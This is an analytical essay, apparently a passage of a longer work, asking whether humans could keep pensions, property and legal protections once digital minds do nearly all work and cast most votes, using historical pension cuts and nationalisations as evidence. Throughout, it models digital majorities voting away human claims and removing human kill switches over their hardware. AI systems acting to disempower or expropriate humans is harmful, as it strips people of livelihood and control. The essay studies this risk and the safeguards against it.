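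Today's retirees fit this theory poorly. They supply little labour and no soldiers, and workers pay most of the taxes, yet Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin estimate that American public spending on people over 65 is nearly 10 percent of national income. They roughly estimate that older Americans consumed 13 percent more per adult than younger ones in 1997.

Votes cannot be the whole reason that states pay pensions. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin review several studies, including one of 50 countries between 1960 and 1975, which find that democracies and other states spend about the same on pensions after accounting for income. Tabellini also found no effect of democracy on pension spending. The Soviet Union let people retire early on pensions much like those in Western Europe, although its pensioners could not vote a government out.

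Family ties and workers' own hopes of a pension fit these facts better. Any government that depends on workers has reason to support their parents and to keep the pensions they are counting on. Kulveit and colleagues say something similar about soldiers and police, since a government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits them from. Retirees are useful to the state through their children, and very few humans would have such a link to digital minds.

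Recipients with less of this protection can lose their payments, as American prisoners did. Most workers do not expect to grow old in prison, and although many prisoners had paid the same payroll taxes as everyone else, Congress stopped their disability payments in 1980 and their old-age pensions in 1983. Voters may blame prisoners more than they would blame humans who could not find work, but Congress needed only ordinary legislation to end payments to people who had contributed, even when the elderly lobby was near the height of its power.

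Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people and can therefore ignore them. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxes on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their labour. This describes the Gulf monarchies poorly. According to Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019), rulers there used oil money to abolish taxes and pay generous subsidies in return for political support, although they later cut some subsidies and raised taxes.

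The record on political rights is also mixed. Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that oil's share of Kuwait's government revenue had risen from 88.7 to 93.2 percent in four years, but the country had not slid into autocracy as the theory predicts. In 2024, however, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

The Gulf states are probably the closest existing parallel to humans living on the work of digital minds. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and outnumber the citizens, but few ever gain citizenship or its benefits. These states depend more on foreigners' labour than on citizens' labour, yet they favour the citizens, who share the rulers' nationality and often their family connections. The citizens' position depends on the foreign workers having no vote, a condition that would not hold if digital minds could vote.

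Gulf rulers also pay partly to avoid unrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this motive by making surveillance and security forces less dependent on people who might refuse an order. They add that a government gains power over its citizens when it provides most of their income. Campbell found that a pension made older Americans more willing to challenge the government, but those pensioners did not have to fear that an official would stop their payments if they wrote to Congress. Humans who depended on a digital government would need the same assurance before their pensions could make them more willing to defend those payments.

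## Pension rights fixed in law

That assurance would have to come from law. A statute can remove officials' discretion over each payment, and some constitutions also protect the statute from hasty changes by the legislature.

### Entitlements, indexation and courts

Workers earn a pension entitlement by meeting conditions set out in a statute, and an official who finds that they have met them must pay. American pensions depend on the worker's wage record, while Latvia ties pensions more closely to contributions. According to Latvia's Ministry of Welfare, the state credits each worker with pension capital and adjusts it in line with wages subject to contributions. In the main pay-as-you-go scheme, this capital is only a figure in an account. Humans who had worked before digital minds took over could claim either kind of entitlement. Humans born later would have no work record and would need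 a law that entitled them to a pension without one.

Automatic indexation raises pensions with prices or wages without a vote, so they keep their value unless legislators vote to cut them. Without indexation, a pension loses half its value in about 14 years if prices rise by 5 percent a year, even if legislators do nothing.

The choice of index would matter much more in a digital economy. Hanson's working estimate is that an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", would double every month, or about 4,100-fold in a year, while wages stayed close to the cost of running an em. A pension tied to the average wage would hardly move, but one tied to the total wage bill would grow with the economy. Caplan, in his review for Econlib, called the growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim".

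Courts can strike down a pension cut that breaches the constitution, and amendment rules can make the constitution hard to change, which lawyers call entrenchment. A common form requires two thirds of the votes for an amendment. If humans had 0.1 percent of the votes, they could block an amendment only if about a third of digital voters sided with them.

### Two rulings on pensions

Ephram Nestor emigrated from Bulgaria to the United States, worked there for decades and became eligible for a pension in November 1955. Congress had passed a law a year earlier ending the pensions of people deported on certain grounds. The government deported Nestor in July 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, and it stopped his pension, which the Cato Institute puts at $55.60 a month. A district court held that he had lost an accrued property right. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed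 that decision in Flemming v. Nestor (1960).

The justices reasoned that a pensioner is unlike the holder of an annuity, who buys an income by paying premiums, because the size of a Social Security pension does not depend on how much tax the worker paid. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision" of the Social Security Act. The Constitution would stop it only from making a patently arbitrary distinction with no rational justification. The justices found a rational justification for cutting off deportees: pensions support spending in the American economy, and a deportee would spend his abroad. They added that it did not matter whether Congress had actually considered this. A digital legislature could easily find a reason to pay humans less that would pass the same test, such as the high cost of keeping a human compared with a retired digital mind.

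The opinion also describes a scheme in which many current workers "will in turn become beneficiaries rather than supporters". That description would not fit human pensions paid for by digital minds, which would never become old humans.

Latvia's output in the first half of 2009 was 18.7 percent lower than a year earlier. In June, parliament cut old-age pensions by 10 percent until the end of 2012, and by 70 percent for pensioners who still had a job. The Constitutional Court of Latvia, in its *Judgment* of 21 December 2009, declared both cuts void from the day parliament adopted them. Latvia's constitution gives everyone a right to social security in old age. The judges accepted that this right does not guarantee a particular amount and that parliament may reduce pensions in a crisis, but they held that people can rely on a pension once the state has granted it. Parliament had given pensioners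 about two weeks' notice, treated rich and poor alike, and made no provision to repay the money later.

The government obeyed the ruling, although it was depending on a bailout of 7.5 billion euros from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Union and other lenders. DW's *No pension cuts* (2009) reported that the ruling had put this bailout in doubt. According to ESCR-Net's *Case No. 2009-43-01*, a summary by a network of human rights groups, the judges rejected the lenders' conditions as a justification for the cuts. Savchenko's *Lenders allow for wider budget deficit* (2010) reported that the lenders then reached a preliminary agreement to let Latvia run a larger deficit so that it could pay the pensions. The judges had allowed until July 2015 for repayment, but a law published on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legislation database, ordered the state to return the withheld money in April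 2010.

The protection had limits. According to Dupate's *The Constitutional Social Security Rights in Latvia* (2016), the court treats pension payments as property but protects them less than property in the "classic" sense. In March 2009, Parliament had also cancelled that year's indexation, as Perova reported in *Pension indexation in Latvia in 2009 in cancelled* (2009), and the December ruling dealt only with the cuts in payments. The government could still cut pensions after proper deliberation, or bring forward a planned rise in the retirement age from 62 to 65, according to the U.S. Embassy in Riga's cable *Latvia* (2009). The age rose by three months a year from 2014 and reached 65 in January 2025, according to Via Baltica's report *Latvia*.

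The later rise in the retirement age from 62 to 65 cost most people more than the pension cut would have. A 10 percent cut for three and a half years would have taken about four months' pension from a pensioner without a job. Retiring at 65 instead of 62 means losing three years of payments, although the Latvian formula takes life expectancy into account and so should return part of this as a higher monthly amount. The judges stopped the cut, which affected people who already had a pension, but parliament remained free to raise the retirement age for people who did not.

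Nestor lost his pension, but most American retirees have kept theirs, although the ruling gave them no stronger legal right than his. Something else must therefore sustain the American scheme, most likely workers' own hopes of a pension, their ties to their parents and the pensioners' lobby. None of these did much for Nestor, a deported foreigner. Latvian law has also treated outsiders worse. Dupate reports that it counted work done outside Latvia during the Soviet period towards the pensions of citizens, but not towards those of "non-citizens", people who had moved there under Soviet rule and held no other citizenship. Humans in a digital society might be treated as outsiders too.

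### Obeying the law and changing it

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has compared future AI systems to Americans with six-figure incomes, who pay roughly a fifth of their earnings to the old. Few would give that much to a 70-year-old stranger by choice. He argues that they pay because they would otherwise have to become outlaws or leave a country where their business is doing well. He thinks AI systems might obey human laws for the same reason, and that those that did would outcompete any that left, unless the rules were too onerous. A 99 percent tax, or a ban on AI systems working legally, might drive them out.

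The argument is strong for any single digital payer. A payer who earns 100 and owes 0.045 for human pensions would gain so little from evasion that a 1 percent chance of a fine of 5 would deter it. Moving to another country would almost certainly cost more than the tax.

The digital electorate could end the tax legally and without moving anywhere. One commenter on Patel's post thought AI systems would be more likely to change the system, perhaps by entirely legal means, than to exile themselves. Another could think of few groups, if any, that had kept political power after losing economic power, and cited the European aristocracy as a typical case of a group that lost both.

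Patel's high earners cannot abolish the tax because most voters earn less than they do. American workers as a whole could vote to abolish it, but they have kept it. The threat of punishment explains why each worker pays, but not why the majority keeps the tax. The other supports have to explain that, and most of them are weak or missing when the payers are digital minds.

Court rulings have the same weakness. When a court rules against one taxpayer, the rest of society supports the officials who collect the money. A ruling against the whole digital majority would depend on digital officials enforcing it against the voters who pay their wages. The Latvian government did obey a ruling it had argued against, but its voters expected to draw a pension themselves or had parents who already did, so obeying was unlikely to lose it many votes.

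### Caplan's hundred generations

A digital majority that was content to leave the law alone would have to remain content for a very long time. Caplan's objection to Hanson concerns the effect of small risks that recur. If each generation has a chance p of expropriating humans, it spares them with a chance of 1 − p. The chance that n generations in a row spare them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does not is

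1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5 percent and n at 100, this gives Caplan's figure of around 40 percent for each human year. At 30 years each, his hundred generations would span about 3,000 subjective years. Digital minds running at a thousand times human speed would live only 1,000 subjective years in a human year, enough for ten successive careers of a century each. But if the danger came with each election, and elections came every four subjective years, a human year would include 250 elections.

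| Chance of expropriation each time | 10 times a year | 100 times a year | 250 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 71.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 99.4% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Caplan's 0.5 percent is optimistic by historical standards, since it implies that property rights would last 200 generations on average, or about 6,000 years. Caplan was writing about seizing everything humans own, which is much harder than voting to end a pension. Latvia adopted three different pension laws between 1990 and 1995. If there are a hundred generations in a year, the risk from each generation would have to be below about one in 76,000 for a human to have a 90 percent chance of drawing a pension for 80 years.

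Hanson had claimed only a reasonable hope, and in his blog post *Caplan on Age of Em* he added that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what came next. In a follow-up on Econlib, Caplan said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. This overstates Caplan's result, which gives humans a 60 percent chance of surviving the first year. Their extinction becomes more likely than not after about 17 months, and the risk over two years is 63 percent, so the objection still has force within the short era Hanson describes.

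Caplan applies it only to minds with a human psychology. In an earlier Econlib post (2016), he wrote that humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as AI systems were psychologically robot-like.

### Whether the risks are independent

Suppose a digital society is equally likely to be one that would never expropriate humans or one that has a 1 percent chance of doing so in each generation, and nobody knows which. The risk in the first generation is then 0.5 percent, as in Caplan's example, where every generation carries the same risk. But the risk over a hundred generations is 32 percent instead of 39, and over a thousand it is 50 percent instead of 99. If a hundred generations passed without expropriation, the chance that the society was the safe kind would rise from 50 to 73 percent.

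Copying would link the risks even more closely. If developers made each generation from the same scan and gave it much the same training, the hundredth would probably vote as the first did. In the extreme case, all hundred would be certain to vote the same way, and the total risk would be 0.5 percent, the same as for a single vote.

The risk of expropriation could also rise over time. Uploads made from existing uploads would have ever more distant memories of their human relatives, and any debt to the humans who built the first digital minds would shrink as payers repaid it. If the risk began at 0.1 percent per generation and rose by 0.01 percentage points each generation, the chance of expropriation within a hundred generations would be 45 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the risk stayed at 0.1 percent.

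Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, gives a reason to expect much less change. Digital people need not age or die, so the voters who made a promise could still be there to keep it. Whoever controlled their virtual environment could also program it to return to an earlier state whenever something forbidden happened, such as a change of ruler or dominant religion. If abolishing human pensions were forbidden, the risk of abolition in each generation could fall almost to zero, unless someone outside altered or destroyed the computers.

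Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing because it could preserve a dictatorship as easily as it could protect human rights. A society that excluded humans from the start could also keep them out permanently. Using it to protect pensions would mean overriding digital voters whenever they decided to stop paying, perhaps by erasing their change of mind. Long lives alone would be a weaker safeguard, because voters who never stopped working would have a lasting reason to abolish the pension tax.

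Caplan's formula also treats a loss as final, which fits expropriation better than a pension cut, since a cut can be reversed. Latvian pensioners lost part of their income for seven months and then got it back. If digital minds went through a hundred generations in a human year, each generation would last less than four days, so a cut that the next generation reversed might end before a monthly payment was due. But few voters among digital minds might have a reason to reverse it.

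### How long the law could hold

Law therefore mainly delays the effects of losing the other supports. It can do somewhat more when voters are indifferent. With a tax of only 0.045 percent of a wage, human pensions might last a long time because nobody bothered to abolish them, and indexation would maintain their value. But if most digital voters came to resent the tax, a constitution would protect pensions only until they could amend it.

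How well this delay protected humans would depend on whether the constitution measured it in calendar time or digital time. If it used digital time and digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans, the two weeks' notice that Latvia's judges found too short would last 20 minutes, and a ten-year wait before a cut took effect would last less than four days. Ten calendar years would protect a 75-year-old's pension for much of the rest of their life, provided the majority could not first vote to shorten the wait.

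## Ownership and retirement contracts

Humans with funded claims, such as shares or land, do not need anyone to vote for their income. Hanson built a proposal on this in 2012, replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who feared that superintelligent machines would compete with humans for resources or hold values that humans disliked. Hanson answered that old and young generations have always had such conflicts, and that the most promising remedy was strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. In a retirement contract, people save while they can earn, and others promise them an income later. In a bequest contract, the old leave money to younger people who agree to stay loyal to something the dead cared about, such as a religion, clan or set of customs.

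Hanson's proposal, like his later analogy with retirees, relies on people's reluctance to weaken a legal order they all depend on. It is unclear whether that reluctance would be strong enough. Chalmers's ideal was a machine whose designers could prove that it, and every machine it built, would always have good values. Hanson thought contracts were far easier and safer, but conceded that they might not work in every scenario.

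The Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future run by robots to a foreign country in which to retire. A retiree has few skills to offer there, and so cares mostly whether the inhabitants respect property and much less what else they value. The post makes an exception for democracies that admit many immigrants, where existing citizens might worry that newcomers will vote to overturn the laws under which those citizens prosper. That exception would apply to humans if digital minds cast 99.9 percent of the votes.

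### Paying for loyalty

Compound interest makes bequest contracts look powerful. A bequest of $1,000 earning 5 percent a year would grow to about $131,500 for loyal recipients after a century. Hanson admits that courts enforce few such terms today because people dislike letting the dead control the living. That objection would not apply to living humans, who could pay digital minds themselves each year.

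Contracts that pay digital minds to stay loyal to humans would also be hard to enforce, because a court needs something it can check. A trustee can confirm that a digital mind tends a graveyard or teaches a human language, but not that it feels loyal. The most useful thing humans could buy would be votes against taxing humans, but most democracies treat paying for votes as a crime. Other groups could also offer digital minds more to drop their loyalty than humans had offered them to keep it.

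Families once used a simpler kind of retirement contract. Literary Hub's *How to Put an End to Problem of American Gerontocracy* cites the historian Hendrik Hartog on Americans who promised to leave their property to relatives in return for care in old age. This suited a nephew who expected to inherit a farm within a few years. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed would wait 10,000 subjective years for the estate of a human who lived another ten, so it would probably want monthly wages instead.

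### Who has to pay

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) lists stock, patents and real estate among the assets that could support humans who can no longer sell their work. He expects such assets to grow in value about as fast as the economy, and warns that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

What an owner gets from each asset depends on what others do. A company pays its shareholders only after it has paid its workers, lenders and taxes, and only if its directors declare a dividend. In a digital economy most directors would be digital minds, and human shareholders would need courts to stop them from hoarding the profits or overpaying themselves.

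Collecting rent on land requires fewer people to cooperate, since a court can evict a tenant who does not pay. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that humans legally own most of the land on Earth and could rent some of it to AIs. But Hanson does not expect uploads to bother buying land outside their cities, in which case most humans would own land that nobody wanted to rent.

An annuity, which pays a fixed sum every year for life, suits people who cannot manage investments, but the insurer has to stay solvent for as long as the buyer lives. For a 20-year-old who lives to 85, that is 65 calendar years, or 65,000 subjective years for digital staff who work at a thousand times human speed.

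An endowment puts shares, land and other assets in the hands of trustees, who must follow a written deed. If the trustees choose their own successors, a new majority cannot simply vote them out. If the deed limits spending, the beneficiaries cannot use up the capital. The limit matters more once people no longer earn wages because, as *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues, a family that squandered its fortune could almost never rebuild it. But the endowment still needs companies, tenants and insurers to pay what they owe, and a court to remove trustees who break the deed.

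### Pension accounts that governments took over

In the 1990s several countries required workers to save for their own pensions in private accounts. Argentina opened its accounts in 1994. In late 2001, as the state ran out of credit, the government forcibly rescheduled the public debt that the pension funds held and converted dollar holdings into pesos, according to Project Syndicate's *Preying on Pensions*. This debt made up more than 60 percent of the funds' portfolios. *Reversing Pension Privatization*, an International Labour Organization working paper, reports that the converted assets lost two thirds of their value when the peso fell. If all the public debt had been in dollars, a typical saver would have lost about 40 percent of the account's dollar value while still legally owning the account.

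In October 2008 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed to take over the accounts themselves. PBS's *The Empty ATM* (2008) put them at $30 billion, held by 9.5 million people, or about $3,200 each. She said she was protecting retirees from the global financial crisis, and the government did have a case against the private funds. Valente (2008), in *ARGENTINA*, reported the government's claim that the state already spent 4 billion pesos a year topping up private pensions. According to the ILO paper, administrative costs had reached about half of contributions in 2002, compared with less than 7 percent under the public system in 1990.

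The Senate passed the law on 20 November by 46 votes to 18, according to the U.S. embassy's *cable 08BUENOSAIRES1680* (2008), on WikiLeaks. The state kept paying existing pensions and began collecting the contributions at once. Savers lost their accounts and joined the public scheme, with an assurance, reported in Mind's *Argentina*, that the state would protect their pensions. Another embassy cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*, put federal securities at 60 percent of the funds' assets, so much of what the state acquired was its own debt. The World Bank's *What Argentina can learn from Argentina* cites *The Economist* as valuing the assets at only $23 billion and reporting that, five days after the Senate vote, the president announced a plan to spend some of the money. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions expert at the Wharton School, predicted in Knowledge at Wharton that retirees would be much worse off.

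Hungary let savers choose between private accounts and the state pension, but on very unequal terms. Anyone who wanted to keep a private account had to sign a declaration by 31 January 2011. MTI's *A hundred thousand stay in private pension scheme* (2011) reported that the state would close all other accounts from March and take their balances. People who signed would lose their right to a state pension, although OSW, a Polish research institute, noted that their employers would still have to pay a 24 percent levy to the state scheme. About 102,000 of just over 3 million members signed. The Orange Files' *Nationalization of Private Pension Funds* puts the sum transferred at 2.95 trillion forints, or about a million forints for each person who moved.

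What those people received in exchange is less clear. XpatLoop's *Hungarian Gov't Scraps 2nd Pension System Pillar* (2010) reports that the government promised them individual accounts within the state scheme and offered to pay out any return above inflation in cash. But Retirement Income Journal's *Hungary Nationalizes Personal DC Account Assets* quotes a government commissioner as saying that future pensions would depend only on income and length of service. Two people with the same income and length of service would then draw the same pension, even if one had saved much more.

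According to *The reform of the Hungarian pension system*, the Hungarian government planned to use 530 billion forints in 2011 and 250 billion in 2012, together about a quarter of the total, to cover the state pension deficit. *The Mandatory Private Pension Pillar in Hungary* (Simonovits 2011) adds that part of the rest was meant to make up for tax cuts. Within the year, IPE, a magazine for pension investors, quoted a remark that the money had "already been spent". Voters did not punish the government. OSW reported that only 37 percent of the public approved of the form the reform had taken, but about 70 percent supported the ruling party.

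Poland had a similar budget problem. Once contributions went into private accounts, the state had to find other money to pay existing pensioners. The ILO paper puts this transition cost at 14.4 percent of GDP between 1999 and 2012. In 2014 the government moved the state bonds in the private funds to the public pension institution and gave savers credits in state accounts instead. By 2018, eighteen countries had fully or partly reversed their pension privatizations, according to Social Protection and Human Rights' *Reversing Pension Privatizations*.

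In all three countries, savers kept a right to a pension, but later workers' taxes would now pay for it. People can accept that exchange when their fellow voters also expect pensions, but humans among digital minds would be giving up property for the promise that a digital majority has least reason to keep.

The funds were also easy to take over. Ten companies ran all the accounts in Argentina and 18 funds held those in Hungary, and the Argentine funds had already lent much of their money to the government. An endowment for all humans would also be easy to take over if it held everything in one place, so humans would do better to spread their assets across many institutions and countries and lend little to the state that taxes them.

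### Taxes, fees and new shares

Inflation can also wipe out most of the real value of an owner's income, even if the owner keeps every asset. A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* argued that a little hyperinflation would make humans' old wealth disappear. This is true of annuities and bonds that pay a fixed sum. Rents and dividends usually rise with prices, so humans who owned land and shares would keep much more of their wealth.

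Shareholders face dilution instead. Suppose humans own all of a company, and each year it gives its digital managers new shares equal to 5 percent of the existing ones. After 20 years humans would own 38 percent. New shares do not harm existing shareholders if the company sells them at a fair price, because it receives money equal to their value.

Fees are just as easy to overlook. The ILO paper cites estimates that charges over a 40-year career would reduce a worker's savings by 20 percent in Bulgaria, 31 percent in Estonia and 39 percent in Latvia.

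A tax on wealth is the most direct threat. A human who needs 45 a year, the pension used in earlier examples, could live on a fund of 900 that yields 5 percent. The table shows how long the fund would take to fall to half its original size if the legislature taxed its value at 2 or 6 percent at the start of each year.

| What the human spends each year | Tax of 2 percent | Tax of 6 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
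| Nothing | Never (it doubles in 23 years) | 69 years |
| 5 percent of what is left in the fund | 34 years | 11 years |
| 45 | 19 years | 9 years |

With a 2 percent tax, a human who spent only 27 a year could live on the fund indefinitely. With a 6 percent tax, no level of spending could continue indefinitely, because the tax takes more than the fund earns. A human who kept spending 45 a year would run out of money after 31 years at the lower rate and after about 18 at the higher. The outcome depends on the gap between the tax rate and the return. If assets doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, a 6 percent annual tax would hardly matter, but digital voters could also choose a much higher one.

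They might do so for respectable reasons. Trammell recommends a steep, progressive tax on capital because he thinks a few owners will otherwise end up with nearly everything once machines do all the work. A retired upload running at human speed costs 0.05 a year and could live on a fund of 1. A tax that exempted fortunes below 10 would therefore exempt the upload and fall on every human with a fund of 900, even if the law never mentioned humans. The majority would also decide who received the revenue.

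Land is more exposed than shares because its owners cannot move it abroad. Suppose a data centre would pay 100 a year to rent the plot under a human's house, and the legislature taxes land at 80 percent of its rental value. A data centre could pay the 80 out of its earnings, but a human with an income of 45 would have to let the plot and move somewhere cheaper. If Hanson is right that uploads will want little land outside their cities, this would happen to few people, since land that earns little rent would also be taxed little.

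Property rights don't protect people's access to things nobody owns, such as the air. Another comment under Hanson's post describes a hypothetical vote by 100 trillion AIs to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would supply oxygen to everyone already alive who needed it, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price.

### People who own nothing

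Many people have no property to lose. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. He thinks a cheap house is an almost uniquely bad way to profit from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. He also expects poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones when their labour loses its value. Spreading capital within each country would then do little for people in countries with little capital.

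So humans as a whole could live on property only if somebody first spread its ownership more widely. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. The table lists the proposals from least control to most, and the last column applies them to a democracy where nearly all voters are digital.

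| Proposal | What each person gets | How it could end in a digital democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | The donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | A majority cuts the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share of the dividends on assets the state owns | A majority gives the dividends to someone else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | A majority taxes or seizes the shares |
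| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down some of the equipment | A majority takes away the devices |

Trammell and Ho also discuss universal basic services, under which the state would provide food and housing as well as schools and hospitals. They rank a sovereign fund above a basic income because a state that owns shares can influence companies and collect dividends wherever those companies move. That helps citizens who control the state, but humans with 0.1 percent of the votes would not control it, so for them the fund would be no different from a basic income.

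Basic capital would serve humans better than regular payments from the state, because no further vote is necessary once they own the shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to provide the shares itself rather than leave people to buy them with a basic income. Many people might save too little, wide ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a state can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

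Kill switches would let people turn off machines, much as strikers withhold their work. Trammell and Ho include them mainly as the extreme case of control, and warn of immense risks if governments implemented them badly. If the machines included the computers that digital minds ran on, humans would be threatening to stop or kill voters, who would have a strong reason to take the switches away.

The cost of basic capital relative to wages depends heavily on when humans receive it. A fund of 900 for each of 8 billion humans comes to 7.2 trillion. If 4 billion humans earned 100 a year and there were no digital minds, this would equal 18 years of everyone's wages. Once 8 trillion digital minds earned 100 each, it would equal less than 1 percent of one year's wages, or a single payment of 0.9 from each of them. But by then humans would need the digital majority to agree to the payment, though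 only once.

Humans could avoid asking by acting early with smaller sums. If asset values doubled ten times, a stake of 0.9 would grow to more than 900. The funds would also have to support children. Two parents with 900 each would together receive 90 a year, so a family with two children would have 22.5 per person until the parents died. Trammell suggests taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child, but this would again depend on voters.

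### Landowners who lost control

Even humans with plenty of property might not keep their position. An essay on an online forum compares them with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries, the aristocracy had become a minor player.

The essay attributes this to the way new wealth arises. Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and most of the gains went to new firms that existing landowners did not own. Landlords also knew too little about manufacturing to charge factories as much rent as they could pay. Even people who invested in industry depended on managers who knew far more about the business. Humans would face the same difficulties with computing power and AI companies, and digital managers would be faster and better informed than any human investor. Small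 investors already have trouble buying into new firms. Trammell reports that private firms, whose shares the public cannot easily buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today.

Readers disagreed about what had happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families ruined by conquest, land reform and revolution. The comparison needs figures on what became of all the noble families, and nobody in the discussion had them.

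The best reply is that humans could lose control without losing their income. Suppose humans own everything at first, and that each time the economy doubles, half of the new wealth goes to newcomers and half to existing owners in proportion to what they have. Human wealth then grows by half with each doubling. After ten doublings, humans would own less than 6 percent of all wealth but would be 58 times as rich. The early stake would have to rise from 0.9 to about 16, or two months' wages, which is still affordable. The essay largely accepts this, and expects that humans could live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

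The reply works for goods that factories can keep making more cheaply, but not for land. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, about a thousandfold over ten doublings, humans who were 58 times as rich could buy less than 6 percent as much land as before. Those who already owned a home could stay there only if they could still afford the property taxes.

Control also helps protect an income. Shareholders who have lost control of a company cannot stop it from issuing new shares to its managers, and humans with 0.1 percent of the votes cannot stop a 6 percent wealth tax. Some noble families in Britain still live on their estates, while families elsewhere in Europe with equally good legal claims to their land lost it to land reform or revolution.

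## Whether fear of precedent would protect human claims

When a majority seizes one group's property, every other group learns that the same could happen to it. Digital minds with savings might therefore leave human property alone even if they don't care about humans. Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees relies on this argument, and so does Assadi's case for letting AI systems own property.

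### Tall people, retirees and Alaskans

In a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill everyone tall. He answered that blond people might be next, and that short people have tall friends. He quoted the passage in a blog post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, and extended the argument to retirees and the idle rich. Coordinating to rob such a group would take effort, so the group would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. After one success, the robbers would find it easier to do again, and everyone would have more to fear. Groups with many ties to the rest of society would be harder to rob, because they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

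An essayist on an online forum had doubted that law could protect humans from much more powerful machines, but partly changed their mind after working through Hanson's claim. The essayist describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority to drop that commitment at the same time, and everyone they approach might report them. Even people who could safely share in the loot would then live among neighbours who had robbed one minority together and could do it again. Neither reason depends on human nature. The essayist gave two other reasons that might depend on it: most people feel compassion for the victims, and most go along with existing arrangements.

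The risk of punishment does little to protect a pension, since nobody is punished for proposing to cut the taxes that fund it. The remaining protection is others' fear that their own claims will be cut next, but a pension cut may not cause that fear. Congress stopped the pensions of prisoners and of deportees such as Nestor, but this did not lead other American workers to abandon the scheme.

Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Shared among some 340 million people, the wealth would come to just under $3,000 each. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they hold back is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan replies that he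 is in much the same position as an Alaskan, whereas AI systems that did all the work would not be in the same position as humans who did none.

### How much fear it takes

A payer that thinks only of money will leave human claims alone if

G < q × V

Here G is what the payer would gain by ending those claims. V is the value of the payer's own claims, such as savings, shares and pension rights, and q is how much the seizure would raise the chance of losing them.

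Suppose honouring human claims costs each payer 1 percent of its income for ever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that cost is worth 0.2 years' income today. If the payer's own claims will bring in as much as it earns now, also for ever, they are worth 20 years' income. The cost is 1 percent of that value, so the payer would lose by cancelling human claims if doing so raised the risk of losing its own by more than 1 percentage point. The interest rate doesn't affect this threshold, because it changes both values in the same proportion.

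The table assumes a wage of 100 a year and varies the other amounts.

| Human claims at stake, per payer | The payer's own claims | Added risk that would deter the payer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tax of 1 a year, worth 20 | 2,000 | 1 percentage point |
| A tax of 0.045 a year, worth 0.9 | 2,000 | 0.045 points |
| A tax of 0.045 a year, worth 0.9 | 1 | 90 points |
| Property worth 400 | 2,000 | 20 points |
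| Property worth 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 points |

The second row uses the pension from earlier examples, which is so cheap that a payer with substantial claims would keep paying to avoid an extra risk of one in 2,200. In the third row, the payer owns only the small fund that an upload needs to retire at human speed, so it has almost nothing to protect. If the upload expects to pay the tax for only 37 days, however, it would save just 0.0045, and an added risk of 0.45 percentage points would deter it. V would also be much larger if the next round threatened the upload's life or wages as well as its savings.

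The last two rows show that precedent protects small claims better than large ones. If humans owned as much as the payers did, a payer that seized its share of human property would break even, even if it were certain to lose everything in the next round. In Hanson's scenario humans own almost everything at first, so early uploads would have the most to gain from a seizure and the least to lose. Fear of precedent would protect humans better once their share of the economy had shrunk.

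Assadi adds a cost that payers would bear even if their own property were never at risk. Other people would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy. A permanent fall of 1 percent in a payer's income would cancel the saving from ending a 1 percent tax. His evidence is Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who had any. Investment might fall much less if a majority robbed only one person in a thousand.

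### An obvious line around humans

The size of q depends on what payers conclude from the seizure. If a majority took the property of everyone whose surname began with A, people whose surnames began with B would worry about their own property. But digital minds could treat taking human property as a single exception, because no other division in their society would be so clear. The forum essayist made this objection and added that a clear line also makes a seizure easier to organize, since each digital mind can expect the others to side with their own kind.

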